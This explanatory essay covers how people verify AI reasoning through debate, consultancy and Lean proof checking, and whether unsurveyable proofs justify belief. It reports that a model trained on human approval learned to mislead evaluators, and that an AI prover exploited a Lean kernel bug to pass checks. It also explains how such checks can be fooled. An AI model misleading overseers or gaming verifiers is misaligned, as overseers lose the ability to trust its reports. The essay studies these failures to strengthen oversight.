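# How a fallible person can verify AI reasoning: proof checking, explanation and debate

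## What must a method do before a person who can err may rely on it?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose knowledge or skill exceeds the supervisor's. In much of this work, an AI system presents a conclusion and an argument for it, and a person, the overseer, has to accept or reject the conclusion. This is easier if the overseer could have worked out the answer alone. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers the harder case, in which the AI supplies an argument that the user could not have produced. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning. Overseers also make mistakes while checking, so a method has to tolerate their errors as well as the AI's.

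Suppose a railway engineer asks an AI system whether a new signalling scheme could ever let two trains onto the same stretch of track. The AI says no and attaches a sixty-page derivation, which the engineer could not have written and would need weeks to read. The engineer might turn to three kinds of help.

In proof checking, someone, often another AI, rewrites the derivation in a formal language, and a proof assistant (software such as Lean) tests every step against fixed rules. The person relying on the result no longer has to follow the steps, but still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim they wanted to verify.

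With explanation, the engineer judges the answer, and the AI tries to make this easier by setting out its reasons in a readable form and answering questions about them. The engineer assumes that the AI is cooperating. Zhang and colleagues point out that an explanation need not describe how the AI actually reached its answer, so the engineer has to check whether the stated reasons are sound.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI argues that the trains can never meet, and an opposing AI looks for a sequence of signals that would make them meet. The engineer reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method depends on true arguments being easier to defend against an opponent than false ones, a premise that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) set out to test in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

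### Convincing people and giving them good grounds

Any of these methods might convince the engineer, whether or not it should. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. They paid people for correct answers to two-option quiz questions. Some participants chatted with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People working alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when the model argued for right answers and 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones.

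The average of those last two numbers is just under 69%. A persuader that argued for truth and falsehood equally often therefore left people about as accurate as they would have been without it, even though it was good at persuading. People did resist somewhat, since they ended up with the model's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. An overseer needs that gap to be as wide as possible, and the share of people a method persuades doesn't measure it.

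The theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1980s, has terms for what a reliable method requires. A *prover* is a strong party that argues for a claim and that nobody has to trust. A *verifier* is a weaker party that questions the prover, runs checks and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Soundness* limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* guarantees that the verifier usually accepts a true claim when the prover argues for it honestly. A method needs both properties, because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

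In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person. They call a review certified for two numbers, δ and γ, if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ. Both limits include errors caused by the person's own mistakes.

Experiments cannot try every possible prover, so they measure error rates with the provers they do try. The *judge* is whoever gives the verdict, either a person or a language model standing in for one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that the judge rejects.

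A low false acceptance rate against one AI is little evidence of a low rate against the next. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model by a standard method that rewards the kind of answers human raters approve. Paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model's answers about a long text were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the evaluators' false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the model had become barely more accurate and the evaluators were no less able than before. This is why the definition of soundness includes the words "whatever the prover does".

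### Why accuracy misleads

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues against scoring an overseer by counting correct verdicts, because if a model is right on 90% of questions, a person who accepts every answer unread also scores 90% and catches no errors. Over 100 answers from such a model, a person who checks each one but misjudges a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones would score only 80%, but would catch 8 of the 10 errors.

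| | Accepts everything | Checks, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 90 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 20% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 2.7% |

The person who checks scores ten points lower than the person who accepts everything, but lets through a fifth as many errors. If the AI is right with frequency *p*, and the judge has false acceptance rate *f* and false rejection rate *r*, accuracy is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The second term, which measures caught errors, approaches zero as *p* approaches 1, so accuracy depends less on catching mistakes as the AI improves. Zhu and colleagues respond with a balanced score that gives wrong answers the same weight as right ones. If we average the rate of accepting right answers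 and the rate of rejecting wrong ones, the person who accepts everything drops to 50% and the person who checks stays at 80%.

The last row of the table also depends on the AI. If the AI were right only half the time, the same checker would accept 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so a fifth of the accepted answers would be wrong. A soundness limit of 20% therefore does not guarantee that an accepted claim is 80% likely to be true, because that likelihood also depends on how often the AI is right.

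False rejection gets less attention, perhaps because people usually worry about gullible overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by language models overseeing compliance work and found that elaborate records of how the work had been done made some models confidently reject correct work. The records did not make the models miss errors.

### Where a human check goes wrong

A person can fail to verify AI reasoning in three ways: by checking the wrong thing, by checking it incorrectly, or by deferring to the AI instead of checking.

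Zhang and colleagues note that a proof assistant checks the formal theorem exactly, but that theorem may not match the informal claim. If the formal version of the engineer's signalling problem treated trains as points without length, the proof could be flawless and the trains could still collide. People can also check the wrong claim when no formal language is involved. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge debates about short stories and sorted the wrong verdicts by cause. The judge had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the wrong verdicts.

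In the same data, judges more often carried out the check wrongly. In 38% of the wrong verdicts the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. One verdict could have several causes, and the percentages are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that people reviewing a list of the steps an AI agent had taken missed small errors that mattered.

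Deference is harder to see, because it often produces the right answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always correct, and let them question it about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, so copying its answers would have scored 75%. After their conversations with it, people scored 71%. They moved toward the model's answer when it was right and, less strongly, when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect this with automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and neglect contrary evidence, and with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes.

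In other experiments, people also often followed wrong advice from AI. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly programmed to be confidently wrong some of the time. Among those who consulted it, over 90% followed correct advice and about 80% followed incorrect advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. A cautious overseer could also decline to give a verdict, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice, most of it wrong, made people almost entirely unwilling to do so.

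Deferring to the AI can be sensible on a single question if the AI is right more often than you are. But it provides no oversight, because someone who always defers accepts every wrong answer, which is a false acceptance rate of 100%.

### Building a judge who knows less than the AI

To test a method, the experimenter must know the right answer, the AI must be able to know it, and the judge must not know it. Researchers have several ways to arrange this, and each leaves the judge ignorant in a somewhat different way.

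One is to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues asked judges about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not, apart from short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew. But such a judge lacks information, not skill, whereas the railway engineer has all sixty pages and cannot follow them. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to gaps in reasoning ability. A time limit is a milder way to withhold a text. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) allowed five minutes for questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

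Another way is to recruit non-experts. In sandwiching, a design Bowman and colleagues took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the result at the end. (For multiple-choice questions an answer key can do the grading, as it did in this first experiment.) The difficulty is that participants bring their own knowledge. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions). Even so, when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that part of the success on the exam questions came from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That habit will stop helping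 once the AI knows everything the person knows.

Debate experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The experimenter assigns the AI the right or the wrong answer with equal chance, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of training on human approval, where the AI's only aim is to be believed. Random assignment exposes deception well, but it removes much of the temptation to defer, since judges have no reason to think that the consultant is usually right. In practice, the overseer sees the answer the AI prefers and knows that such answers are mostly correct. Recchia and colleagues used *open consultancy*, which is closer to practice because the AI picks its own side.

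Much of the published evidence comes from weaker language models acting as judges, because they are the cheapest weak judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. It is doubtful how far results from model judges apply to people.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students and three language models whether answers to competition mathematics problems were right. When they saw only the answer, the students judged correctly 84% of the time and the models, which had to respond without reasoning first, 55%. When they also saw the written justification, the models' accuracy rose to 85% and the students' fell to 81%. A researcher who tested only those models would have concluded that justifications help a great deal. When the models could reason before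 judging the answers alone, their accuracy came much closer to the students', so part of the mismatch was a difference in ability that an experimenter can correct.

Other comparisons of model and human judges have had mixed results. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark of model judges, found that some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches about as well as the raters agreed with one another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that model judges scoring legal reasoning agreed with each other but not with the human annotators. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that people would reach the same verdict.

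Carro and colleagues directly tested substituting models for human judges. People judged more accurately after reading a debate, but the results for model judges were mixed. However, before any debate, the people picked the true statement 41% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models, picked it about 85% of the time. A judge that already knows most of the answers is hardly a weak overseer, even if it ranks below the debaters on general benchmarks. The researchers also put beliefs about the topic in the models' instructions, true for half the judges and false for the other half. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at about 91% with true beliefs and about 13% with false ones, an average of roughly 50%, and the results across models were still mixed. That makes it less likely that higher starting accuracy explains the whole difference between people and models.

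## What does a person still have to check when a computer has checked the proof?

A proof assistant checks an argument's steps in place of human judges, who often make mistakes in following them. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while he worked at Microsoft.

Until recently, people translated proofs into such software by hand. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems can now do this translation, known as autoformalisation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second without a break would take five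 months. The part a person still has to read is usually far shorter, but it is easy to get wrong.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains statements and proofs in a formal language. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a category of objects, and a proof as an object of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by confirming that the object belongs to the type, which is a mechanical task.

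For longer theorems, the person or AI writing the proof gives short commands, and the outer layers of Lean expand them into a complete proof. These layers are large and may contain bugs, so Lean's design does not rely on them. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the expanded proof and accepts or rejects it.

Proofs can cite earlier results from a library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count. Proofs also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Its three standard axioms let a proof treat two statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and merge related objects into one. Users can add further axioms. They can also write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean will fill the gap with a placeholder axiom and issue a warning.

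When a Lean file compiles without errors or warnings, Lean has interpreted every statement, and its kernel has accepted a proof of each theorem from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes this from whether the statement is the intended one, which Lean cannot check.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a two-line Lean definition stating that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. It looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include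 zero, and the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. The definition still compiles because it only states the claim and contains no proof for Lean to check. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero corrects the statement.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, since no proof of it could compile. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the formal version of the railway engineer's problem mistakenly assumed that some signal shows red and green at once. No railway satisfies that assumption, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the trains never meet as well as a proof that they always do.

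Such slips are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks over five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, including the modified copies in circulation. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software could certify a fault, such as a statement that is false or one whose assumptions contradict each other. (Many problems appear in several copies, so these counts are not error rates.)

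Some faults came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean gives every subtraction and division an answer, so among natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore change meaning without any visible sign.

### Four questions about AI-written code

Buzzard was writing about a release by OpenAI. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematics papers, on each of which its models had worked for an average of three hours, according to OpenAI's figures in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Some came with Lean code. Before anyone concludes from such code that a theorem is correct, Buzzard wants them to ask four questions:

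1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

He had no reason to expect failures, but in November many of the OpenAI papers had not yet gone through all four.

A person still has to check that the theorem the computer verified is the one the paper claims. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture. For the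 remaining theorems, roughly 250, a person can compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper.

How much a person must read for this comparison has little to do with the length of the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that L. Alpöge released in November 2026 fills 175,187 files, but its statement is a single definition. Schiller (2026) confirmed in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that this definition was already in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture has no Lean proof in Buzzard's account, but just stating it takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions.

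The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is an intermediate case. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it. The file that states the theorem depends on over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what it means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

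That is reasonable evidence that the definitions don't accidentally leave out any of the groups. If one did, the list would be incomplete, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. It is much weaker evidence that no definition lets in too much. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove, and the proof would still compile.

Researchers have some tools for catching statements that are too easy to prove. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one used in an autoformalisation project. The software replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The project added this test after missing a flaw in a formula about Fresnel integrals. The formal version looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but its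 assumptions could not all be true. The paper also warns that none of the project's checks is perfect.

*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with Lean code, describes a more adversarial test. The code at first assumed several results from the literature. The mathematicians let an AI agent spend several hours trying to derive a stronger theorem than they believed possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumed results. Success at either would have exposed an inconsistency. The agent did not derive the stronger theorem, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources. The mathematicians then began proving the assumed results in Lean, and they still read the main formal statements themselves.

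Leaving other AI systems to compare statements has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had autoformalised large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who went through one of the books. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

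Errors of this kind spread if other people build on the definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns, partly for this reason, that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

A motivated specialist can learn to make the comparison. Taylor (2026) estimates in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalised his own papers correctly. But he already knew exactly what those papers were meant to prove. An overseer given an unfamiliar theorem by an AI has to learn the mathematics of the statement as well as the notation.

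A person still has to check that the code compiles, which can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Schiller's build of the Riemann hypothesis proof took 52 hours on 20 cores. Most overseers will rely on someone else's report that the code compiled.

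A person still has to check that the code proves the theorem as stated, because code can compile without doing so. An imported file may contain a `sorry` or an extra axiom. Code can also change how Lean interprets a statement, so that a familiar name means something else. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with deliberately deceptive code, and recommends a tool called *comparator* for both.

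To use Comparator, a person writes the statement in a separate file that they trust. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, shows that the settings specify the trusted file, the AI's file, the names of the theorems and the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the AI's file in a sealed-off environment, checks that its theorem is identical to the trusted one, and runs the proof through the kernel again and, optionally, through a second kernel. The table shows what each check in The Lean Language Reference achieves, from weakest to strongest.

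| Check | What it catches | What it leaves on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Gaps and errors in the theorem's own proof | Gaps and added axioms in imported files |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | Gaps and added axioms anywhere the proof depends on | Code that adds theorems without sending them to the kernel |
| Run the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that never went through the kernel | Code that changes how Lean interprets the statement |
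| Use comparator with a second kernel | Deliberately deceptive files, and bugs in only one kernel | The sealed-off environment, Lean's logic, and bugs that affect both kernels |

A person also has to check that the statement means what was intended, because none of the four checks does this. With comparator, that person at least knows to read one short file and the definitions it uses.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a small example of errors in how proofs are described. In November 2026, the AI model that writes the website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the model judged that thirteen sentences on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

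### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

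De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel skipped a check on part of one kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. The error was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda did perform the missing check, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, already fixed in a newer version. The false proof was accepted only because both bugs were present.

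De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as people keep both programs up to date. That seems right, but the episode weakens a common argument for double checking, that two separately written programs will rarely fail on the same proof by chance. An AI that searches for any proof the checkers will accept may find the rare proof on which both fail. Kumar thought the match between the two bugs was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

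Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that made Lean report success without an ordinary kernel check. They expect models trained by reward to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

Experts disagree about the best defence. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, favours an older design by the computer scientist Robin Milner. A small protected part of the program contains the rules of inference, and the rest of the software can create theorems only by calling that part, so the program doesn't need to store complete proofs. Lean stores them, which makes its files large but allows other programs to recheck the proofs. Paulson doubts that this rechecking is worthwhile, because he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's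 kernel had missed.

De Moura reported in his postmortem two days later that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. The AI found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses, although these mistakes were found by deliberate search, not in a theorem that anybody relied on.

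*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has since added more kernels, and that a single command now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Lean's developers made a second version, written in the language Rust, that is unlikely to share them.

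The remaining difficulty is the size of some projects. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura writes that the current method of rechecking does not scale to the largest projects. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

Even a perfect kernel would be only as reliable as the logic it implements, but mathematicians have strong reasons to trust Lean's logic. Hales finds some reassurance for mathematicians used to set theory in Benjamin Werner's 1997 work, which translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into a slightly strengthened set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the known result that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many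 "inaccessible" cardinals, which are very large infinite numbers. Someone who already trusts set theory of that strength takes on no additional logical risk by using Lean.

### The theorem and the argument in the paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It released both a written paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code confirms the theorem but does not guarantee that the proof in the paper is correct.

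They begin with a much simpler example, the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)² and (*x* + 1). The Lean code proves the theorem, but the user's argument is still wrong.

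This happens because the AI in such systems usually writes a Lean proof with the paper as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the proof still follows the paper. If the paper's argument contains an error, the AI can only succeed by departing from it.

In the Navier–Stokes case, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the Lean code differ. The first is a lemma that bounds the size of an equation's solution and its derivatives up to order *m*. The paper's bound uses derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs them up to order *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The second is a bound related to fluid pressure. The paper's version depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean version also depends on a second and is proved by different steps.

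Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. The final theorem may not need the stronger lemma. Their evidence matters to someone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere or learn the method from the paper, because that person would be relying on a written claim that the kernel never checked. Someone who only needs to know whether solutions can blow up can rely on the formal theorem once they have checked its statement.

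They also argue more broadly that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, without showing that such a number exists. If it does not exist, the text is defective, and a faithful translator should refuse it. But no program can decide in general whether such a number exists. Lean does not require a proof that it does, because its library function for "the smallest number such that" returns 0 when there is none, and the code still compiles.

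The argument shows that no translator can be right about every possible text. We can learn little from it about how often translators fail on ordinary papers, where mathematicians normally prove that the things they define exist.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which takes up the Navier–Stokes dispute, accepts that code can compile without translating an argument faithfully. In the dispute over the Riemann hypothesis proof, which came without a written paper, a critic named Nielsen made the opposite mistake. Nielsen noticed that one geometric condition in the code is defined simply as "true", and inferred that the code did not contain a proof of the hypothesis.

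Schiller traced the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends and found the empty condition among them. But the final statement is the standard one from Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A pointless intermediate step doesn't invalidate a derivation that a sound kernel has accepted, just as adding the line "true is true" doesn't invalidate a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. Schiller did not rerun the proof through independent kernels, but cites reports from others, including Lean's developers, who did.

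A formal proof can establish a theorem even if its argument is strange, and the written proof that accompanies it can still be wrong. In OpenAI's October release, a sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. If one of them had come with a correct formal proof, its theorem would have been proved, but the written proof would still have contained the error.

### Which claims have a formal statement

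Mathematics suits proof assistants because its claims are about defined objects. Computer programs suit them almost as well, since a programming language can also be defined exactly. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) points out that once the statement about a program is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, apart from some practical concerns such as updating proofs when the code changes.

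Proving software correct used to take prohibitive effort. Engineers verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Langley expects AI to take over much of that work. People would then mainly have to specify what the program should do, and proofs would not catch an error in that specification.

For claims about the physical world, someone first has to build a formal model. The railway engineer's model would describe track sections, signals, and trains with a certain length and braking distance. A theorem could then cover every sequence of signals, including those that no test would include. It would apply to the real railway only as far as the model describes it accurately. Two trains could still collide if wet leaves on the line doubled the braking distance or a sensor failed to register a train, even though the theorem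 would remain true.

Artificial Wasteland reports this problem in its own files. In most of the further mismatches it listed, a file proved something exact about a definition, while the web page described the thing the definition stood for. Linking the two with software helps only a little. *From Dependency to Compositionality* describes Eigenius, a database that accepts a Lean proof as verified only if every term in its statement corresponds to an entry in a catalogue of real-world concepts. This ensures that "train" in the theorem refers to the catalogue's entry for trains, but a false assumption about how quickly trains stop would still pass.

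Formal proof is still useful to the engineer because it separates the assumptions from the reasoning. Instead of a sixty-page derivation, the engineer reads a statement and a list of premises, such as "every train stops within 900 metres", which people can test on the track. Formal proof helps much less with whether a patient should have an operation, or whether the new signalling is worth its price, because the answers depend on uncertain evidence and on what people value. An AI could write premises for such a question in Lean and derive an answer, but nearly all the disagreement would then be about the premises, which the kernel accepts as given.

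## Can a proof that nobody understands justify belief?

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a four-page note instead of a paper. He wrote in it that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. According to Fukui (2026) in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, by the next day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib had certified it. Nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers.

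Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about whether a proof that nobody understands gives people good reason to believe the theorem. The dispute began with the first major computer-assisted proof, in 1976.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by contradiction. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of 1,834 configurations, but no map containing any of them could be the smallest. A computer took over a month to check the configurations.

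*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 argument about the four-colour proof. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, formalisable and *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. The four-colour proof was convincing and formalisable, but nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Anyone who believes the theorem therefore relies on a machine having worked properly, which is a fact about the physical world. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that people knew the theorem from experience instead of by reasoning alone.

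His argument uses "surveyable" sometimes to mean that a person can check each step, and sometimes to mean that a person can take in the whole proof at a glance. Secco and Pereira suggest separating *local* surveyability, the ability to check the steps, from *global* surveyability, the ability to see why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. A reader who has checked none of the 1,834 cases in Appel and Haken's proof can still get some global grasp of it from the outline above. Someone could also check every line of a long calculation without seeing why it works. A proof assistant takes over only the local check.

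Other philosophers soon replied. Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since a good mathematician's argument is still a proof even if I can't follow it. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who must decide whether to believe the result and can rely only on the check. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that computer calculation is partly empirical, but thought the same of calculation by hand. Appel recalled that people over forty at an early talk could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculations.

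Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known partly from experience, but argued that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. The second point is more useful to an overseer, who needs to know how strong the grounds for a belief are, not just that they are empirical.

### Trusting a checker

The philosopher Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends his view by comparing computers with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning. They don't test their memory first, and the proof doesn't include the premise "my memory is reliable". Burge held that people are entitled to rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it. He thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way,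 because it carried out their own reasoning and they understood what it did at every stage.

Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right would give us some reason to believe the genius, but not the kind of reason a proof gives. Duede and Davey think language models are in the genius's position, since nobody knows what procedure the models follow. But if a model writes out a formal proof, people can run it through a checker they understand. Duede and Davey conclude that a person can gain mathematical knowledge this way even if no human could survey the proof.

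They also say that this knowledge is independent of experience, which is more doubtful. Burge once said the same about knowledge gained from other people's words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later considered this a big mistake, because a person has to see or hear the words first. The same objection seems to apply to reading a computer's output.

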